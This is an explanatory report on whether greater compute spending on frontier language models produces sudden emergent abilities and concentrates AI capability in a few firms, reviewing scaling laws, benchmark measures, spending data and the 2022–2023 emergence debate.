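# Will more spending on frontier language models bring sudden new abilities, and would that concentrate AI capability in a few firms?

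## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The models have improved greatly since 2020, while their developers have used more and more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and researchers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

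Some researchers and economists expect more than steady improvement. They argue that further spending will carry models across thresholds at which unexpected abilities appear, and that the few firms able to pay will then pull away from the rest. If they are right, governments may get little warning of a dangerous ability, and a handful of companies will decide who gets to use it. The argument has four links:

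1. More spending buys more compute.
2. More compute lowers a model's loss, the average error of its text predictions, by a predictable amount.
3. Lower loss sometimes brings abilities that nobody expected.
4. Such abilities favour the firms that can pay for them.

Each step in the claim can be true while the next is false. A company can buy the compute and still train a mediocre model. Loss can fall as planned without the model gaining any surprising abilities. A model can gain a surprising ability that rivals match within months.

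AI capability could also become concentrated in a few firms without any sudden new abilities. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* summarises a 2024 talk by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who argues that predictable returns to compute attract investment, and that the high cost of training may then leave the market to a few firms. Evidence against sudden abilities would therefore weaken one argument for expecting concentration, but not Korinek's.

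### From money to compute

Spending is the easiest part of the claim to document. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates on its *Trends in AI* page (updated November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability of their date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2, although they cover somewhat different years. Most of the growth in compute has come from bigger budgets.

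Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. After that, keeping up the same growth in compute would require more chips running at once. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers publish few such numbers, so larger runs may well exist.

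The training runs depend on a far larger construction programme. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year totals $720 billion to $740 billion, and Amazon and Google have told investors to expect more in 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gave a 2026 total of as much as $828 billion for five technology companies. The pace has begun to strain even these firms. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reported a Reuters analysis of Fitzgerald's four companies and Oracle, which found that their capital spending from January to September exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time since 2011, at $556.9 billion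 against $542.9 billion.

Much of that money doesn't go to training frontier models, because the same companies also rent computing power to customers and run their own products on it. Anthropic's prospectus, filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before a public share sale, gives a closer view of what a developer itself spends. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. The bill for the same months of 2025 was $2.33 billion, though Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) pointed out that revenue was growing even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the filing that serving customers took at most 27% of the half-year's compute bill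 and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That estimate doesn't separate the three, so it doesn't show how much any one model cost.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the bill for compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, with spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, so the leading developers can grow faster than the supply only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that they still have room to do so, because others hold much of the world's AI compute. Once the leading developers have taken over a large part of it, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry can build, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years and $38 billion to build.

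A developer does not need to have that much cash itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover much of the investors' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Which firms can pay therefore depends partly on lenders' and suppliers' confidence in their future revenue, and that group could grow or shrink quickly.

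### How compute becomes a model

A model starts as a mathematical function with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage, and the training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token. The program then works backwards through the function, adjusting each parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that developers specify this procedure but not its results. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards.

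Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes similar attempts more likely. After training, a model that writes out long working before it answers uses more compute on each question and often answers better. Korinek treated this relation as a second scaling law, alongside the one for training. A developer that spends more on compute may therefore use it for a bigger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, or longer working on each question.

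Abilities can also improve without further training. CSET gives the example of telling models to think step by step, which made them much better at mathematics. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study in which changing only the tools, context and feedback around the model GLM-5.1 raised its success rate on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%. A new ability is therefore weak evidence about the effect of spending until we know what else changed.

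### The scaling law, and what it leaves out

For pretraining, the relation between compute and loss is regular enough to write down. In a simple form the scaling law is

L(C) = E + A/C^a

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss, which is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and a are positive constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained.

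To illustrate how the returns shrink with invented numbers, suppose E is 1.7, A is 1 and a is 0.1. Compute is measured in multiples of a run that costs $10 million, and cost is proportional to compute.

| Cost of the run | Compute C | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 2.70 | |
| $100 million | 10 | 2.49 | 0.21 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 2.33 | 0.16 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 2.20 | 0.13 |

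Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss that remains above the floor. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs an extra $9 billion and lowers the loss from 2.33 to 2.20, a smaller improvement than going from $10 million to $100 million, which costs an extra $90 million. A developer can predict the improvement from the next run and still find it too small for the money. Whether the $9 billion is well spent depends on what a model can do at a loss of 2.20 that it could not do at 2.33, and the formula does not predict that.

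Loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text, so it can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model learns to add, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to almost 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than five millionths, far too little to notice on any scaling curve. CSET notes that models with lower loss tend to do better at many kinds of task, but loss is a poor guide to performance on any one of them. On three-digit addition, the example that writers on the subject cite most, models scored badly up to a certain scale and then much better, while loss fell smoothly.

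### Two measures of ability

Since loss does not settle what a model can do, researchers turn to tests, and two summary measures come up often. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

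expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

where m is the model's capability, d the difficulty of the benchmark and s its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of results and then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

A benchmark's slope greatly affects how sudden a gain in capability looks. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain would look gradual to someone who followed only WeirdML and steep to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

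The index uses no information about compute or release dates, so it can serve as a separate check on whether progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, proposes this use. But the ECI is also a kind of average, so a jump in one narrow skill may hardly move it.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading that figure as the time a model can work alone, or as a 50% chance of success on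 every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure covers much less ground than the ECI. It also has few tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present task set, a warning it added in May 2026 along with its figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The measure is therefore least reliable at the top of its range, where a sudden change would now appear.

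### What "sudden" can mean

People who call an ability sudden may mean any of three things, and they often don't say which.

The ability's score may rise from almost nothing to almost full marks over a narrow range of compute. Researchers, mainly at Google, had this in mind in 2022 when they called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

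A rise in ability may instead be steep against calendar time, which a rise that is steep against training compute need not be. If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, an ability that rises sharply over a tenfold range of compute would take about 17 months to do so. But the public sees only the models that developers release. If a company trains no models in the middle of that range, or doesn't release them, the ability will seem to appear in a single day.

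Progress can also speed up in calendar time while the curves stay the same. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. On ARC-AGI, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points, which is 11 months at the faster pace and more than two years at the slower one.

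Finally, the ability may have surprised forecasters, which depends on the forecasters as much as on the model. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley has run forecasting competitions with money at stake. By CSET's account, the researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their 2022 predictions for the following year were much closer, perhaps because progress had become more regular or perhaps because they had learned from the first miss. A smooth trend can surprise forecasters if nobody extrapolated it, and forecasters can also correctly predict when a steep jump will happen.

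### Abilities that tip and markets that tip

The word "tipping" also has two meanings here. An ability tips when models go from useless to useful at a task, while a market tips when several competing firms give way to one or a few dominant ones because some advantage grows with a firm's size or lead. Neither necessarily causes the other. If four developers pass the same threshold within a few months, the ability has tipped but the market has not. Korinek used social media as a comparison. It tipped through network effects, as people joined the services that others were already on. Korinek thought those effects were weaker in AI, where they come mainly from collecting users' feedback.

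Market share is also a poor guide to capability concentration, meaning how few organisations can build or use the most capable models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The gap in capability is much smaller. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and many of which come from Chinese firms, about four months behind the best closed ones. A company could also have the strongest model in the world without selling it, and revenue figures would not show that lead.

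Ownership of chips is a third, separate matter. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. But having more compute has not reliably produced leading models. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay published that spring in the newsletter Second Thoughts, counted five companies able to spend billions on a frontier model and judged that Meta, xAI and Google were getting little success for their money. xAI was handing over one of its two giant data centres to Anthropic. By Epoch AI's (2026) estimates, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI during 2025, yet it led one widely used index of model intelligence in October 2026.

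Judgments about which firms are ahead quickly go out of date. The essay called Google the most surprising failure, but only months later Benaich's October survey described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Google first in a ranking of the answers that people prefer. Testing a claim about concentration therefore requires counting the leading firms at several points in time.

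### Four questions for any case

An experiment or a model release can test the chain if the record answers four questions about it.

Testing the claim requires knowing what the developer spent or changed. If a model is larger, has had more reinforcement learning and comes with better tools, any of these may explain its new ability, but only an effect of size would be evidence for bigger pretraining runs. Experiments are best for separating these causes because researchers can hold everything else fixed. Commercial releases are the least useful, since companies seldom publish the compute or the cost.

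Anyone who claims that a new ability appeared suddenly should state how sudden it was, which test and scoring rule were used, and whether the scores are plotted against compute or date.

A forecast of a sudden jump in ability counts for most when it was written down before the model was trained and gave a number that could have turned out wrong. Explanations offered after the jump count for less because they are easier to produce.

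The lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and a follower's model that reaches the same level. Its length depends on whether having an ability means building a model with it, downloading one, or paying for access to someone else's. Paying customers may get the ability on the day of release, on terms the owner can change, while competitors need months to build it themselves. A developer may also use a model internally for some time before anyone outside hears of it, and counting from the public release then understates its lead.

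## The 2022 reports of abilities that appeared only in large models

The idea that larger models gain new abilities grew out of a change in how researchers gave tasks to language models. Before 2020, getting a model to do a new task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put some solved examples into the prompt (the text a model receives), added an unsolved case and let the model continue. They called this few-shot learning, although the model's parameters don't change. They tested it on GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Researchers could then test one model on hundreds of tasks without training it for each one.

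On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic was an exception. The smaller models failed at almost all of it, while the largest got 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

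Another 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, described "phases of learning" in the same family of models. The smallest models gave almost no probability to the right answers when asked to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones got both right.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

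In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic generalized from such observations in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, arguing that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Besides addition, they cited a test of general knowledge, discussed below, and a test of programming, which is a much weaker example than addition. In the programming test, Google's models wrote many programs for each problem. The share that solved it rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

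Recent work supports the idea that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than a hundred pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Models learned each token mostly within a short stretch of training, and the overall loss curve was smooth because these stretches came at different times for different tokens. But predicting one token in one context is much narrower than a useful ability, so abilities need not appear as abruptly.

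An ability that develops gradually can also surprise people if nobody thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a use they oppose. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 63% for a model with 52 billion parameters, against 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that had scored the same defendants. The model also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and no developer had set out to build either the ability or the bias.

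In the same paper, Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make a large training run less risky, because a company knows roughly how much average improvement it is buying. They also named cost as a barrier to entry. GPT-3 had cost an estimated several million dollars to train, and the largest models that anyone could download for free were ten to a hundred times smaller than the industry's largest. Yet about a year after GPT-3's announcement, companies including AI21 Labs in Israel, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea produced a burst of models roughly its size or larger. Universities mostly had to rent access to such models.

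### The definition and the thresholds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of published results, defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays at the level of guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it.

The survey's inference that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolation applies only to extrapolation from scores on the task itself. Those scores give no sign of when they will rise while they stay flat, but some other measurement of the same small models might. The definition also sets no size for the "smaller" models. A model with two parameters lacks any such ability, so almost everything that language models do would qualify if the comparison started with small enough models.

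For few-shot tasks the survey drew on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. These are some of the thresholds it listed:

| Ability | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
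| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Arithmetic has the most detailed record. The next table shows Brown and colleagues' scores, from prompts that each included 50 solved examples, alongside the compute figures Wei and colleagues collected.

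| GPT-3 model | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% | 80% |

Accuracy on two-digit addition rose steeply, from 12% to more than half with less than twice the compute. Three-digit addition is harder to judge because OpenAI trained no models between the 13-billion-parameter one, which got about one in twelve sums right, and the reliable one, which used 14 times as much compute. The survey put the threshold for three-digit addition at the 13-billion-parameter model. In this literature, a threshold is the point where scores begin to rise from their lowest level, which can be well before the ability becomes useful.

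The threshold also differed between model families. On a similar set of arithmetic problems, LaMDA rose above near-zero scores only at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. A smaller LaMDA, which Google had trained with the same compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, still scored close to zero.

The general-knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to mathematics. Random guessing scores 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The full model used 43 times as much compute as the next smaller one, which has 7 billion parameters. A steady gain of about 21 points for every tenfold increase in compute would fit those two results as well as a sudden jump. Because the small models all scored near chance, we can tell that improvement sped up at some point, but not how sharply.

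### How common the jumps were

To find out whether such cases were typical, researchers needed many tasks and one way to measure them. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that researchers contributed from many institutions, supplied both. Its creators proposed two indicators, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts: linearity and "breakthroughness". For a series of models ordered by size,

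breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring models)

The result is negative if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest. Suppose five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60. The total gain is 60 and the median step is 1, so breakthroughness is 60. If they score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, the median step is 15 and breakthroughness is 4. The first series gets the higher value because its one huge step doesn't raise the median. Linearity uses the mean instead and ranks the two series the other way, at about 2 and 4. A weakness of breakthroughness is that it is sensitive to tiny differences near the floor. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 60 describe almost the same history as the first series but give a value of 600.

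Wei and colleagues instead sorted 210 tasks by hand. They classed 67, about a third, as emergent, meaning that performance jumped. Another 58 improved smoothly, and 45 stayed flat, with no model doing better than chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size. The labels rest on judgment, since any cut-off for "near chance" is debatable. Two of the researchers had to agree before they called a task emergent.

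The type of task was little help in predicting which tasks would show sudden jumps. Analogies had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the most famous examples, had a fairly low share. Loss may be a better guide. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that scores on six breakthrough tasks from BIG-bench rose sharply once the models' perplexity, which is loss on another scale, fell below 8. But those six tasks were chosen because their scores jump, so the result doesn't show that the same threshold would apply to other tasks.

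### What the comparisons could not separate

Wei and colleagues used model families that companies had already trained, usually in a few widely spaced sizes, and that were not designed for studying emergence. Jason Wei later conceded that a dense enough series of models might well show a continuous rise, but replied that researchers still could not predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. The two-digit addition results support his reply, at least for that one task.

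Larger models often differed from smaller ones in more than size. DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on nearly seven times as much text as the 7-billion-parameter version. LaMDA's arithmetic ability appears at exactly the model size where Google more than doubled the training text, so the extra data may explain some of that jump. The GPT-3 and PaLM families give clearer evidence of the effect of size, because all the models within each family were trained on the same amount of text.

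Whether a model has an ability depends on more than its size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, even though both had more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data, including more code and more languages, as one possible reason.

Each point on these graphs is also normally a single training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much luck matters by training hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a steady rise by chance.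 Individual models did either learn the skill or fail to, and below a certain size none learned it, so the paper doesn't conclude that the jumps are illusions. Its experiments used small models and partly reset models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so how much luck matters in frontier models is unknown.

The survey also counted prompting and training methods as emergent if they helped only larger models. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and Tay (2022) reported in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that it did nothing for smaller models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but raised large models' scores to 57%. Such a result applies to one method, and a different method may help smaller models. Wei and other Google researchers had first found that training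 on written instructions harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger ones. If the model size needed keeps falling, it won't keep poorer developers out for long, which matters for the argument about concentration.

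### Does more scaling bring more surprises?

In a later essay, Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gave four reasons why the phenomenon matters:

1. Extrapolating from smaller models does not easily predict emergent abilities.
2. Developers do not specify them, since they train the model only to predict the next word.
3. Nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows all the abilities that have already emerged.
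4. Further scaling should bring more of them.

Critics had objected that strict scoring creates many of the jumps. Wei answered that people asking for a sum want exactly the right number. The case for spending more depends on the fourth reason, which had some support by 2022. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on Word in Context, where guessing earns 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was poorly suited to comparing two sentences and suggested building a different kind of model. Google instead scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using nearly nine times the compute and the same amount of text, and the score rose clearly above chance.

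No model before PaLM had beaten chance on 87 of the tasks in the hand-sorted list. PaLM models beat chance on 42 of them. The 62-billion-parameter version did so on 14, using less compute than GPT-3. Only the largest PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, beat chance on the other 28, or about a third of the 87. So a large increase in scale did bring a batch of new abilities at least once, though PaLM's better recipe may be partly responsible.

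Wei's inference is, however, a very loose forecast. It generalises from past surprises without specifying the next ability or the compute needed to produce it. Wei and colleagues did call the 45 flat tasks candidates for future emergence, but these were simply all the BIG-bench tasks that no model could yet do. They also allowed that some abilities might never emerge and that others might appear and then stall at a low level. If the next model showed nothing new, that would not refute the inference, because the threshold could still lie higher.

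Models have since made progress on some of the candidate tasks. The list included writing programs, and METR now tests AI agents on programming jobs that take people hours. Grok 4's training run used about 200 times as much compute as the largest PaLM model's, but developers also added reinforcement learning and better tools over the same years, so the progress can't be credited to scale alone. In 2022, a company deciding whether to pay for a training run ten times larger could infer from Wei's argument that models would probably improve on some task on the list, but not which task or whether ten times the compute would be enough.

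## The 2023 finding that the jumps depend on how answers are scored

A model's score depends partly on the metric, the rule that turns its answers into a score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three researchers at Stanford University, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps reported the year before. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, but the researchers doubted that the models themselves change suddenly and unpredictably at a certain size. They argued that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as it grows, and that a strict metric turns this smooth rise into a jump.

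### How a strict metric makes a jump

Suppose the right answer to a problem is k tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. Under exact match, an answer earns 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the tokens succeed or fail independently of each other, then

expected exact-match score = p^k

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the tokens that someone would have to change, add or remove to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving out additions and removals, the expected distance is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For answers of ten tokens, the two metrics compare like this:

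| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five errors, but the exact-match score stays close to zero. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error, but the score rises from 35% to 90%.

Under the scaling law, p rises smoothly as models grow. Because the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of p, the exact-match score equals e^(−k × loss). Suppose that every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on the answer's tokens, starting from a model with p = 0.5. Successive models would then get all ten tokens right 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% of the time. The score rises from almost nothing, but over a ten-thousandfold increase in size. The steepness of the jump depends on how fast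 the loss falls and how long the answer is.

A model's chances of getting each token right are not really independent. A model that has learned to carry digits, for example, will tend to get the whole sum right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and used the formula as an approximation. They wrote that one step in the appendix "would make most mathematicians cry".

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right option more probability than any other. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. The same change lowers the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24. For two options, that score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option.

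Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand completely right. On a 100-question test, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it indistinguishable from a model with no ability. The test would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one correct answer.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such tiny success rates without writing thousands of new questions. They let a model attempt the same problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. If the first success came on attempt 50,000, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 50,000. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate grew steadily with model size. The method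 doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small differences.

### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 because anyone could query it. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the problems with longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that every model, even the smallest, got exactly the right answer more often than chance. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

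This is good evidence that small models had some hidden ability, but weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly. At the time, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's arithmetic had improved most between the last two, which differ 26-fold in size, and results from these four models can't show how it improved between those sizes. In 2020, OpenAI had also tested a 13-billion-parameter model, which got 55.5% of two-digit sums right, against 11.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The answers to these sums have at most three digits. Even with k = 3, the formula implies that the chance of getting each digit right rose from 0.49 to 0.82 for less than twice the compute. Exact-match scoring made that improvement look bigger than it was, but it was still large and steep.

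The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises two more objections. The first is that token edit distance may reward answers that look right over answers that are nearly right. A model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 is wrong by 7,000 but loses credit for only one token. The second is that the graphs based on extra test problems have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

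For the other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models themselves should appear under any reasonable metric. Applying the breakthroughness formula to BIG-bench, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Among the tasks that Wei had hand-labelled as emergent, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps did not show up under the other metrics, so the 92% share does not simply reflect how common those two metrics are.

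The count of five depends on a cut-off. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues required a breakthroughness above 100. The survey's example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, reaches only 8.5. The survey suggests that values between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but its example falls below that range too.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some jumps could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which researchers can combine with about 40 metrics and ten model families, so many combinations are possible and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

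They next took tasks on which Google's LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Models that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they got credit only for classifying every image in a short series correctly.

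The image experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they can't establish that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some of those jumps might be genuine.

### Why the threshold still matters

As Wei argued in the case of sums, the strict score is often the one people care about. The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost nil to almost certain within a short time. Barak argued that many real tasks are like this, especially those involving reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, p^k describes the work itself as well as how it is scored.

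Much of this dispute is about what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if the score on a task jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues reserved the word for sudden, unpredictable changes in what the model produces. Both descriptions can fit one model, because its chance of getting each token right can rise smoothly while its chance of completing the task goes from negligible to high. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose argument the survey summarises, use the word more strictly. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers had found a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it, so a graph of scores could not show whether an ability is emergent.

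Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, for many tasks, a sudden jump in scores need not mean that something new switches on inside the model at a certain size. But steady improvement can still cross a practical threshold. A customer may have no use for a model that completes a ten-step job 35% of the time and pay well for one that completes it 90% of the time. A developer could therefore earn more from the last small improvement in p than from all the earlier ones, which is a reason to keep spending even when loss falls slowly. The finding is somewhat reassuring about dangerous abilities, because a finer metric may reveal progress in models that still fail every attempt.

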